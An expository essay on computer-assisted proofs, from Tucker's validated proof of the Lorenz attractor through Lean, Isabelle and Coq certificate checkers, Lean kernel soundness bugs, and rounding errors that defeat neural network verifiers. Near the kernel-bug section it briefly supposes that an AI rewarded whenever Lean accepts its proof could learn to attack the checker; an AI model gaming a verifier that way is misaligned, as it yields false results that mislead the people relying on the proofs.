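In simulations, almost every trajectory approaches a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and then switches irregularly between its two wings. Trajectories that start close together soon separate. Mathematicians could not derive this behaviour from the equations, so they studied a "geometric model", a simplified flow defined to have the desired properties. In 1998 Stephen Smale published a list of problems for the next century, and the fourteenth was to decide whether the real equations behave like the model. In *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale’s 14th Problem*, Tucker (2002) proved that they do.

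A simulation cannot settle the question. A small difference between two trajectories grows on average by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches size 1 after about 40 units. The computed picture still looks the same on every run, but it covers only a finite time, which may be too short to show the long-term behavior. With 22 in place of 28, for example, trajectories can wander between the wings for a long time before they converge to a point. A computer also has only finitely many floating-point numbers, so every simulated trajectory must eventually repeat itself, unlike a truly chaotic one.

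An enclosure must widen at least as fast as the trajectories inside it separate, so intervals do not remove this growth. Tucker's proof avoids the problem by following each trajectory for only one lap.

### One validated step

A validated solver first finds a box that provably contains the solution throughout the step, then uses that box to bound the error at the end of the step. One example is the equation x′ = −x with x(0) = 1 and a step of length 0.1.

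1. Guess that x stays in [0.8, 1.1]. As long as it does, x′ lies in [−1.1, −0.8].
2. At that speed, x moves by between −0.11 and 0 during the step, so it stays in [0.89, 1]. This lies inside the guess, so x never reaches the edge of the guessed interval and the assumption about its speed holds throughout.
3. By Taylor's theorem, x(0.1) = x(0) + 0.1·x′(0) + 0.005·x″(s) for some time s during the step. Here x″ = x, which lies in [0.89, 1], so x(0.1) lies in [0.90445, 0.905].

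The true value is 0.904837…. More Taylor terms would narrow the enclosure. Tucker's program stops at the speed term, which gives [0.9, 0.911] in this example, and uses short steps to keep the enclosure narrow.

If the new interval does not fit inside the guess, the program has to enlarge the guess or shorten the step. For x′ = x² with x(0) = 1, no guess works for a first step longer than 0.25. The solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, so a solver that accepted every step could report a solution where none exists. Euler's method, which adds the step length times the current speed, makes this error. With steps of 0.5, it returns 1.5, 2.625 and 6.07 for t = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

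### Why the boxes grow

The width of a sum of two intervals is the sum of their widths. A solver that adds an interval of movements to an interval of positions therefore never narrows the enclosure, even when the true solutions draw together, as they do for x′ = −x. Tucker reduces this overestimation by following each corner of a rectangle separately, in its own small box. The outermost points of the rectangle's image usually come from its corners, and the program checks this using the signs of partial derivatives. If the check fails, the program follows a whole edge.

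Rewrapping causes a second kind of growth. Consider the equations x′ = −y and y′ = x, which rotate the plane. After an eighth of a turn, a square with sides of length 1 stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square around it has sides of length √2. If the solver replaces the tilted square with the upright one and repeats this at each eighth of a turn, the sides have length 16 after a full turn, although the true image is the original square. Shorter steps increase the growth, and the factor per turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the step length shrinks.

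One remedy is to rotate the coordinates with the flow. The solver stores a set as a centre plus a matrix times a small axis-aligned box. A rotation then changes only the matrix, and the solver has to wrap only the new errors from each step. Other representations keep more information about how the coordinates depend on one another. INTLAB's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox* presents a solver based on Taylor models, which represent the solution as polynomials plus an interval remainder.

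Tucker's program instead cuts any rectangle that becomes wider than a fixed limit and follows the pieces separately. Each piece still grows a little when rewrapped, but the flow pulls all of them towards the attractor, so they overlap and their union stays thin. The overestimation is then comparable to the size limit. The drawback, as with Flyspeck's subdivision, is a larger number of pieces.

### Tucker's proof

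Tucker places a horizontal plane at z = 27 and considers the points where trajectories cross it from above. The return map R sends each such point to the next one on the same trajectory. A property that holds for every return can be applied repeatedly to draw conclusions about all future time.

The program must first find a region N of the plane to which every trajectory that leaves it returns. It divides the plane into squares with sides of 1/128 and starts from a single square. It encloses the points where trajectories from that square return to the plane, adds every grid square that the enclosure touches, and repeats the process for the new squares until there are none left to add. The final list had 7,260 squares. The equations are symmetric, so a mirror image of the list covers the other half of the region. The coordinates of every corner are multiples of 1/256, which can be stored exactly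 in binary, so the input error of INTLAB's intval(0.1) cannot occur.

Trajectories that stay in N might all converge to a single loop, which would not be chaos. To rule this out, the program gives each square a cone, meaning a range of directions at least 5° wide. It encloses the partial derivatives of R and checks that R maps every direction in a square's cone into the cone of each square that R can send its points to. If a direction falls outside one of these cones, the program widens that cone and recomputes its square.

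The last condition is that R stretches small displacements along these directions. To Tucker's surprise, it does not always do so. In some places the computed bounds allow a displacement to shrink to 12% of its length in one return. But trajectories reach the places where R contracts most only after passing close to the origin, where the stretching is very large. A separate program multiplies the bounds along every possible sequence of squares, and the results show that displacements along each trajectory are stretched by a total factor of at least 2.79 within 31 returns.

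This factor needs to exceed 2 because segments can be cut. Some points of the plane flow into the origin and never return, and they form a curve that can cut a small segment in two. If the segment has more than doubled in length since the last cut, the longer piece is longer than the original segment. Repeating the argument gives ever longer segments until one stretches across a whole section of N. The images of that segment then spread over the entire attractor.

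The step-by-step method fails near the origin because the flow slows to a standstill there. Suppose a trajectory enters a cube of half-width 0.1 around the origin, at a distance d from the surface of points that flow into the origin. In the linear approximation, it leaves after a time ln(0.1/d)/11.8, which grows without limit as d shrinks. The program therefore stops stepping when a rectangle reaches the top of the cube. Tucker proves by hand that a slight change of coordinates makes the flow inside almost exactly linear, with an error governed by a constant of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A formula then gives the place and direction of exit. If a rectangle crosses the surface of points that flow into the origin, the program splits it, and the two parts leave on opposite sides.

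The computed conditions all hold strictly, since the returns lie inside N, the cones map inside cones, and the expansion exceeds a threshold. They therefore still hold after any sufficiently small change in the coefficients 10, 28 and 8/3, and the attractor persists.

The computation took about 100 hours on 20 workstations. Its trusted base includes 3,800 lines of C++ and an interval library of nearly 9,000 lines. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) reports that Tucker later found and fixed some bugs in the program. These bugs strengthened the case for a formal check.

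### The formal check in Isabelle

Immler wrote a general solver for differential equations in Isabelle instead of verifying Tucker's C++ code. He proved that any result the solver returns encloses the return map and its derivative. The solver uses a more accurate stepping method than Tucker's and replaces boxes with zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that can tilt with the flow.

Tucker's output, a list of squares with their cones and expansion factors, served as the certificate. Immler merged the squares into 400 larger rectangles and loosened some of the bounds to allow for differences between the two solvers. The check then confirmed for each rectangle that its returns stay in the region, that the cones map into cones, and that the stretching is at least as large as stated.

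The run took 6 hours and 33 minutes on 22 cores, or about 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's program needed about 30 hours on a different machine, so the verified solver took between four and five times as long. The slowdown was far smaller than for Flyspeck's inequalities because Immler ran the verified algorithm as compiled code. Flyspeck had done this only for its graph enumeration, with the same additions to the trusted base. Better algorithms also helped. An earlier version needed about 7,000 processor-hours just to enclose the attractor, without cones or derivatives, and the new one could do the same in about three processor-hours.

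The formal theorem covers less than Tucker's. Immler assumes the bounds on the flow inside the cube, which take up more than 24 pages of Tucker's article. He used an unverified program to check that the expansion factors are large enough, and he did not formalise the argument that leads from the cones and factors to a chaotic attractor. Isabelle confirmed the large numerical part of the proof, assuming the analysis near the origin. The formalisation has more than 40,000 lines, of which only about 3,000 are specific to the Lorenz equations.

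### Proving that a solution lies near a numerical one

A different strategy is to compute a whole solution with ordinary software and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. This is the approach of the Krawczyk test, but the unknown is now a function, which one can describe by the infinite list of its Taylor coefficients. In the radii polynomial method, the differential equation becomes F(x) = 0, where x is that list and x̄ is a numerical approximation with finitely many nonzero coefficients. Let A† be an approximation to the derivative DF(x̄), and A an approximate inverse of A†. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, state four bounds for a ball of radius r around x̄:

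| Bound | What it measures | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| ‖A·F(x̄)‖ ≤ Y₀ | The residual, multiplied by A | 0.018 |
| ‖I − A·A†‖ ≤ Z₀ | The error of A as an inverse of A† | 0.002 |
| ‖A·(A† − DF(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₁ | The error of A† as a derivative | 0.46 |
| ‖A·(DF(c) − DF(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₂·r for every c in the ball | The change in the derivative across the ball | Z₂ = 2.8 |

The ball contains exactly one solution if A is injective (it sends no nonzero list to zero) and

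p(r) = Z₂r² − (1 − Z₀ − Z₁)r + Y₀ < 0.

To see why, let T(x) = x − A·F(x). T moves x̄ by at most Y₀, and within the ball it multiplies distances by at most Z₀ + Z₁ + Z₂r. It therefore maps the ball into itself if Y₀ + (Z₀ + Z₁ + Z₂r)r < r, which is the inequality above. The multiplier is then less than 1, so applying T repeatedly converges to a single point where T(x) = x, and so A·F(x) = 0. For a linear system, Z₁ and Z₂ are zero, and the condition becomes r > Y₀/(1 − Z₀), the approximate-inverse bound from the section on linear systems.

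The last step, from A·F(x) = 0 to F(x) = 0, requires A to be injective. Hénot and Takayasu (2026) point out in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* that for finitely many unknowns this follows from the other bounds. For infinitely many it does not. Suppose that F(x) is the list x − x̄ with an extra 1 placed in front, and that A deletes the first entry of a list. All four bounds then hold with the value 0 and p(r) = −r, so a checker that did not test injectivity would wrongly confirm that a solution exists. F(x) = 0 has no solution, because its first entry would require 1 = 0.

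The values in the table come from an example in which Wang and colleagues certify a power series for √(1/3 + t) with |t| ≤ 1/4. The approximation is 0.5774 + 0.866t − 0.6495t². The size of a series is the sum of |aₙ|/4ⁿ over its coefficients aₙ, which is at least as large as the value of the series anywhere in the range. p(0.0996) is about −0.008, so the exact series lies within 0.0996 of the approximation. With the same four values, p(0.044) is also negative, so the error is below 0.044. At t = −1/4 the actual error is 0.032.

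A computer can check these infinite-dimensional bounds because A has a simple form. It acts as an ordinary matrix on the first coefficients and, for differential equations, divides each later coefficient by its index n. Differentiation multiplies the nth coefficient by n, so the two operations nearly cancel, and what is left shrinks as the approximation includes more coefficients. For the Lorenz equations, Wang and colleagues use 31 coefficients per variable and obtain Z₁ = 0.15 × 62/31 = 0.3. Here 0.15 is the length of time covered on either side of the start, and 62 bounds the derivative of the equations' right-hand side. With nine coefficients, the same formula would give more than 1 and the test would fail.

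With finitely many unknowns, the method gives very narrow bounds. Hénot and Takayasu apply a version with only two bounds to a resting point of the Shimizu–Morioka system, which has an attractor similar to Lorenz's. Newton's method returns 0.6708203932499369 for one coordinate, and the test proves that the error is below 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. They also prove that a trajectory connects two resting points. A simulation could not prove this because the trajectory takes infinite time to get from one to the other. Their interval library also guards against the intval(0.1) problem by marking a result as "not guaranteed" if an ordinary floating-point number enters the calculation, unless the user declares the number exact.

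### The radii polynomial method in Lean

In earlier proofs of this kind, the user had to trust an interval library and inequalities derived by hand. Wang and colleagues have proved in Lean both the general theorem and the estimates that reduce the four bounds to finite calculations. The certificate consists of rational numbers from an outside program, and Lean checks that they satisfy the conditions.

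How much the user has to trust depends on how Lean does the arithmetic. For the square root, Lean's small kernel evaluates everything, and the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel would be slow for larger calculations, so the Lorenz proof runs some of them as compiled code. Lean records each result as an additional axiom, which adds seven (three for the residual, one for the derivative matrix and three for the size of the approximate solution). The user has to trust the compiler for these steps, much as with Immler's check, but Lean can list exactly which theorems depend on them.

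The Lorenz theorem covers a single trajectory, starting from (1, 0, 0), for times between −0.15 and 0.15. This is only a fraction of one lap, and the theorem proves nothing about the attractor. Wang and colleagues leave trajectories that connect resting points, such as the one Hénot and Takayasu found, to future work. They used AI agents for the formalisation and report that agents can produce statements that Lean accepts but are bad at designing a well-structured library.

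### Fluid singularities found by neural networks

The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add friction. For both, mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, that is, whether some quantity can become infinite in finite time, as the solution of x′ = x² does. A simulation cannot follow a flow to infinity. It is often possible, however, to look for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up:

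u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−α) · U(x/(T − t)^β).

Here T is the time of the singularity and U is a fixed, smooth profile. The solution 1/(1 − t) has this form, with α = 1 and a constant profile. A computer can approximate U, and it then remains to prove either that the true flow stays close to the approximation or that an exact profile lies near it.

This has worked with profiles from conventional numerical methods. Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen proved in 2022 that a frictionless fluid spinning inside a cylinder can develop a singularity. *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains that they obtained their profile by solving rescaled equations forward in time. That method has trouble with unstable singularities because, as Quanta Magazine reports, tiny numerical errors stop them from forming.

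Neural networks offer a way around this. A physics-informed neural network represents the unknown function, and training adjusts it until the residual of the equations is small. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that such networks had found unstable singularities to near machine precision, and described this as the accuracy needed for computer-assisted proofs. But as with a linear system, a small residual proves nothing without a bound on how much the equations can magnify it. *ML-Based Approaches for Computer-Assisted Proofs in PDE* (Prat Colomer, 2025) therefore uses the networks' output as a starting point for interval arithmetic and fixed-point arguments.

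For the Euler equations in unbounded space, that work is unfinished. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar found an approximate profile with a neural network in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026). They converted it to splines, which are piecewise polynomials and easier to bound, and present the result as evidence of a singularity. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), reduces the proof to a finite list of numerical conditions, but nobody has yet certified that they hold.

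Meanwhile, AI-assisted mathematics has answered the larger question of whether solutions of the fluid equations can blow up. In September 2026, OpenAI showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In the same month, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth external force. Tao (2026) describes their method as repeatedly adding small, localised, high-frequency corrections to a flow, which does not require a neural network's profile. In November, they and Matei Coiculescu proved the result without the external force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that proof exists in both human-readable form and Lean. Solutions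 of the Euler equations can therefore form singularities in unbounded space, but no one has yet proved whether they can form one with the profile that the network found.

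## Rounding-error certificates checked inside a proof assistant

Engineers often need to know how far the output of a floating-point program can be from the exact value of the formula it implements. Static analysers compute bounds on this error without running the program, but a bug in the analyser can make the bounds wrong. Becker, Zyuzin and colleagues (2017) present FloVer, a program that checks an analyser's bounds, in *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4*. They proved it correct in two proof assistants, Coq and HOL4. FloVer handles formulas built from the four basic operations, but not loops, conditionals or functions such as the sine.

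### A certificate for x·y + z

The certificate contains the formula, the range and precision of each input, and the range and error bound that the analyser computed for every subexpression. It contains no proof steps.

Suppose a double-precision program computes x·y + z, with x in [1, 2], y in [3, 4] and z in [0, 1]. With u = 2⁻⁵³ as in the first section, the analyser might supply the second and third columns of this table:

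| Subexpression | Range | Claimed error bound | Bound the checker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [1, 2] | 2u | 2u |
| y | [3, 4] | 4u | 4u |
| z | [0, 1] | u | u |
| x·y | [3, 8] | 25u | 24u + 24u² + 8u³ |
| x·y + z | [3, 9] | 36u | 35u + 26u² |

The checker works upwards from the inputs to the whole formula.

1. It recomputes each range with interval arithmetic and confirms that the claimed range contains it.
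2. Storing an input as a double changes it by at most u times its size, which gives the first three error bounds.
3. The errors in x and y change the product by at most 2·4u + 4·2u + 2u·4u = 16u + 8u². The machine then rounds a number no larger than 8 + 16u + 8u², which adds at most u times that number. The total is below 25u, so the claim for x·y passes.
4. For the sum, the checker starts from the 25u it has just accepted and adds u for the error in z. Rounding the sum adds at most u·(9 + 26u). The total is below 36u, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.
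5. It confirms that no computed value can overflow.

FloVer does all this in exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding. It can still reject true claims. If the analyser ignored products of two errors, it would claim an error bound of 24u for x·y, and FloVer would reject the certificate because its own bound is slightly above 24u. Yet the claim is true. Doubles between 1 and 2 are 2u apart, so rounding x changes it by at most u rather than 2u. Similar reasoning for y and the product shows that the error is at most 12u.

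The soundness theorem guarantees, for every formula and certificate of this kind, that if all the checks succeed, the program runs without overflow or division by zero and its error is within the claimed bound. A second theorem connects this result to the bit-level definition of IEEE arithmetic, but only for double precision and only if no value is subnormal (too close to zero to keep full precision). It would not cover z = 10⁻³¹⁰ in the example.

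Gappa, an older tool, also derives rounding-error bounds from ranges and produces a certificate for a proof assistant. Its certificate is a full proof that applies library theorems step by step, whereas FloVer's contains only the results, so the checker must redo the calculation.

While testing FloVer, Becker and colleagues found a bug in Daisy, the analyser that produced their certificates. Daisy checked that the exact value of a denominator could not be zero, but did not check the computed value. In 1/((1 + x) − 1) with x between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, for example, the exact denominator is x, which is positive, but in double precision 1 + x rounds to 1, so the computed denominator is 0. FloVer checks the ranges of both the exact and computed values and rejects the certificate.

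FloVer's bounds are usually close to those of FPTaylor, a more elaborate analyser, though for one of the turbine formulas FloVer's bound is about four times as large. Checking time depends heavily on how the checker runs. On the largest benchmark, with 269 operations, Daisy took 10.6 seconds to produce the certificate. Checking it took almost five hours inside HOL4 and about two minutes inside Coq. Becker and colleagues also compiled the HOL4 version with CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, and the compiled program checked the certificate in 1.1 seconds. The code that reads the certificate file has no correctness proof, so it remains in the trusted base.

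### LeanCert: from a Boolean check to a theorem about real numbers

FloVer bounds the error of a program, whereas LeanCert proves statements about exact real quantities, such as eˣ·cos x ≤ 3 for every x in [0, 1]. LeanCert is a Lean library that Wang and colleagues use for their radii polynomial proofs. The search for a certificate can take place outside Lean, as LeanCert's documentation illustrates with the claim that x·eˣ ≤ 5 for every x in [0, 1.2].

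1. A Python program uses its own fast arithmetic to estimate how many Taylor terms of eˣ are needed. In the example it settles on 15.
2. It writes a line of Lean code containing the expression, the interval, the bound and the number 15.
3. Lean runs a function called checkUpperBound, which evaluates the expression with interval arithmetic. It returns "true" if the upper endpoint of the result is at most 5.
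4. A theorem called verify_upper_bound turns this answer into the inequality for every real x in the interval.

The developers proved this theorem once, for all the expressions the function supports. By the inclusion property, the computed interval contains every value of the expression, so if its upper endpoint is at most 5, so is every value.

A hand calculation shows why the number of terms matters. On [0, 1.2], eˣ is below 4, which we can use to bound the remainder of the Taylor series. Stopping at the term in x gives

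eˣ ≤ 1 + 1.2 + 4·1.2²/2 = 5.08.

The bound on x·eˣ is then 1.2 × 5.08 = 6.096, which is too large. Including the term in x² gives eˣ ≤ 4.072 and x·eˣ ≤ 4.8864, so the check succeeds. The true maximum is about 3.98. Lean rejects a true claim if the Python program proposes too few terms, but no number of terms will make the check succeed for the false claim x·eˣ ≤ 3.9.

LeanCert also includes checks for integrals and roots. The root checks are based on the Newton and Krawczyk tests described in the section on linear systems. LeanCert can prove a bound on an interval by proving it on each half, as Flyspeck's checker does.

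### FloatLib: floating-point numbers that Lean can reason about

LeanCert's theorem about x·eˣ does not bound the rounding error of a program that computes x·eˣ. Proving such a bound in Lean requires a definition of floating-point arithmetic that can be used in proofs. Lean's built-in floating-point type is of little use for this because Lean's kernel cannot compute with it. Lean's reference manual shows, for example, that the kernel cannot confirm 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0 by calculation.

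In *FloatLib*, George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) define floating-point numbers within Lean's logic. They prove that rounding to the nearest number changes a value by at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers. They also prove that the computed sum of two numbers is the exact sum, rounded once, if the result is finite. Similar theorems cover other operations, and users can define their own formats.

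Following these definitions literally would be slow, because adding a very large number to a very small one produces a long exact integer, and rounding then discards most of its digits. FloatLib therefore has several faster implementations of each operation, such as lookup tables for small formats. Each comes with a proof that it gives the same result as the definition for every input. The library chooses between them by estimated speed, so a bad estimate can waste time but cannot change a result. For some divisions, one routine proposes a quotient and another checks it, as with a certificate.

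A correctness proof would be of little use if the definition it relies on differed from IEEE arithmetic. George and colleagues compared FloatLib with an established test suite on more than 102 million calculations and found no differences. The suite cannot cover every input, but it provides independent evidence for the definition, the one part that the proofs assume is correct. FloatLib is still slower than MPFR for binary arithmetic.

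George, in *So, how fast is numerical computation in Lean?*, reports how a newer release performed on eleven existing benchmarks. George deliberately used problems written by others because developers who write their own examples can easily favour their own tool. The release has three main tactics, commands that construct a proof automatically. One evaluates floating-point statements such as 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75, another proves inequalities by interval arithmetic and subdivision, and the third proves bounds on rounding error.

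- The interval tactic alone proved 281 of the 291 statements in a benchmark called LLM2Cert.
- FloatLib proved all 39,994 floating-point conformance tests in one family from SMT-LIB, a standard collection of problems for automated solvers.
- Calculations with 4,096-bit floating-point numbers ran inside the kernel at what George calls a surprisingly low cost.

Other results were weaker. George describes some as "rather embarrassing" and writes that things "get a bit worse" on nonlinear real arithmetic. The conformance tests are also easier than the inequalities, because each is a single calculation with known inputs, which needs no subdivision and leaves no room for overestimation.

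### Evaluation in the kernel and in compiled code

A LeanCert proof requires showing that a particular function returns "true". As in the radii polynomial proofs, Lean can establish this either in the kernel or with the tactic native_decide, which runs compiled code and records the result as an axiom. native_decide is usually much faster, but it adds the compiler and the runtime (the supporting code that compiled programs use) to the trusted base.

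LeanCert uses compiled evaluation by default. Users can instead require evaluation in the kernel, with no fallback to compiled code, or choose an automatic mode that tries the kernel first and reports when it switches to compiled evaluation.

The difference matters in practice. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch the company found in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function should return an empty text by its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the company used this one to “prove” Fermat’s Last Theorem in a few lines.

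The Lean team merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. The kernel had worked correctly, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed the additional one. A numerical checker is unlikely to hit this bug by accident, but it relies on the runtime's large-integer arithmetic, and a mistake there could make it accept a false bound.

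FloVer's CakeML version avoids this trade-off because the CakeML compiler has a correctness proof. Lean's compiler does not have one, although Lean's developers want to verify parts of it.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

Even when the kernel checks every calculation, users must still trust the kernel itself. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July.

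de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean users can define new types of data, including nested ones, such as trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested type into a simpler auxiliary type before checking it. If the definition included a parameter that none of the type's components used, the parameter disappeared in the translation and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could then lead to a proof of anything. Lean's ordinary interface catches such expressions, so an author had to bypass it and send the definition directly to the kernel. An honest numerical proof was therefore very unlikely to trigger the bug.

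The developers published a fix an hour after the report, and the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) are dated the same day. The previous release, six days earlier, fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

More worryingly, the false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Running a second checker makes a false proof harder to construct, but only if the user keeps both checkers up to date.

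Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knows of no case in which one detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers HOL Light's design, which does not require the program to store complete proofs. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that such a checker can reject proofs that exploit a kernel bug, but these bugs were found by a deliberate search, not in a published proof that people had believed.

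The longer-term fix is to prove the checkers correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), de Moura announced a command that rechecks a whole project and, in its strictest mode, runs four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, which is fast enough for routine use.

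Users must still trust the official kernel, which checks con-leche's correctness proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime, which con-leche runs on. To guard against compiler and runtime errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. To go undetected, a bug would have to affect both languages' compilers or runtimes in the same way.

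Rechecking does not remove the risk of native_decide, because the exported proof contains the result of the compiled calculation as an axiom, which a kernel can report but cannot check. A user who wants several kernels to check the calculation therefore has to run the numerical check in kernel mode.

These precautions matter more if the author of a proof might be looking for bugs to exploit. An AI system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could, in principle, learn to attack the checker. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

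### When the formal statement means something else

A correct kernel guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

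That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement true for the wrong reason, or weaker than intended. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture about multiplicity that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

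Numerical claims have an advantage in a proof assistant because their statements are usually short. The claim that x·eˣ ≤ 5 on [0, 1.2] fits on one line and uses only standard functions, whereas a reader has to get through about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

Claims about floating-point programs are easier to get wrong. FloatLib has a function that converts floating-point numbers to real numbers, and because Lean requires a value for every input, the function converts infinity to 0. In double precision, the square of 10²⁰⁰ overflows to infinity, so one could prove that the real value of the computed square is at most 1, although the true square is about 10⁴⁰⁰. George and colleagues avoid this by requiring in their theorems that the result be finite. A user who omits that condition can write a valid proof of a misleading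 claim.

The statement also has to describe the operations that the program performs. Many processors have a fused multiply-add, which computes a·x + b with only one rounding. George and colleagues compare it with separate multiplication and addition in a format with 16 binary digits, for a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact product a·x is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. The fused operation returns the correct answer, −2⁻¹⁸, but the separate operations round the product to 1 and then return 0. A theorem that the result is 0 therefore holds only for the program that uses separate operations, even though both programs implement the same formula.

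The same question arises when a program runs on a graphics processor. TorchLean, the neural network framework for which George and colleagues first developed FloatLib, separates proofs about real numbers, rounded numbers and individual bits from the fast code that runs on the hardware. According to TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics*, all three levels are defined in Lean, but the claim that the fast code matches those definitions is either an explicit assumption or needs a separate certificate.

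## Neural network verifiers defeated by rounding

A neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Given a network, an image and a small number ε, a neural network verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. If this is true, the network is called robust at that image. Some verifiers limit the Euclidean distance between the images instead of the change in each pixel.

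A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. The margin over a rival label is the chosen label's score minus the rival's. To prove that the classifier's choice stays the same across the region, it is enough to prove that the margin over every rival stays positive there. Like the Kepler inequalities, this is a claim about every point of a box, but the box has one dimension per pixel. A small greyscale image has 784 pixels, so cutting the box along every axis is infeasible.

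### Interval bounds through one layer

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. The last step is called a ReLU. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

Let the input be (0.5, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5].

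1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.7, 1.1], and the ReLU changes nothing.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], which the ReLU turns into [0, 0.3].
3. h₁ + h₂ lies in [0.7, 1.4], so the margin lies in [0.2, 0.9].

The margin is always positive, which proves the claim. The computed interval is wider than the true range, [0.3, 0.7], because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. If the network subtracted 0.75 instead of 0.5, the interval would be [−0.05, 0.65] and the proof would fail, even though the true margin never falls below 0.05.

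This method is called interval bound propagation. Tools such as DeepPoly and CROWN reduce the overestimation by carrying linear functions of the inputs from layer to layer, and DeepZ uses zonotopes, as Immler's differential equation solver does. All of these can reject true claims. Complete verifiers are meant to settle every case. One of them, MIPVerify, turns the question into an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose input could have either sign, and uses a commercial solver to find the smallest margin.

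### The same network, added up in a different order

The calculation above assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at nearly every step, so its result depends on the order of the additions and on the precision. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, whereas (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format many networks use, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas in double precision it gives 1.

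A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the person who trained the network rarely chooses the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They trained networks to be robust on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They took 32 images from each collection that the verifier MIPVerify had certified, and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched the certified region for an image that the running network labelled differently, and did so for five PyTorch implementations of the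 same convolution, a common type of layer.

| Convolution method | MNIST claims refuted (of 32) | CIFAR-10 claims refuted (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Default method, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm, GPU | 7 | 25 |

In total they refuted 82 of 320 claims. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the refutations. MIPVerify's solver also works in floating-point arithmetic, so the experiment does not separate the verifier's own rounding errors from those of the network.

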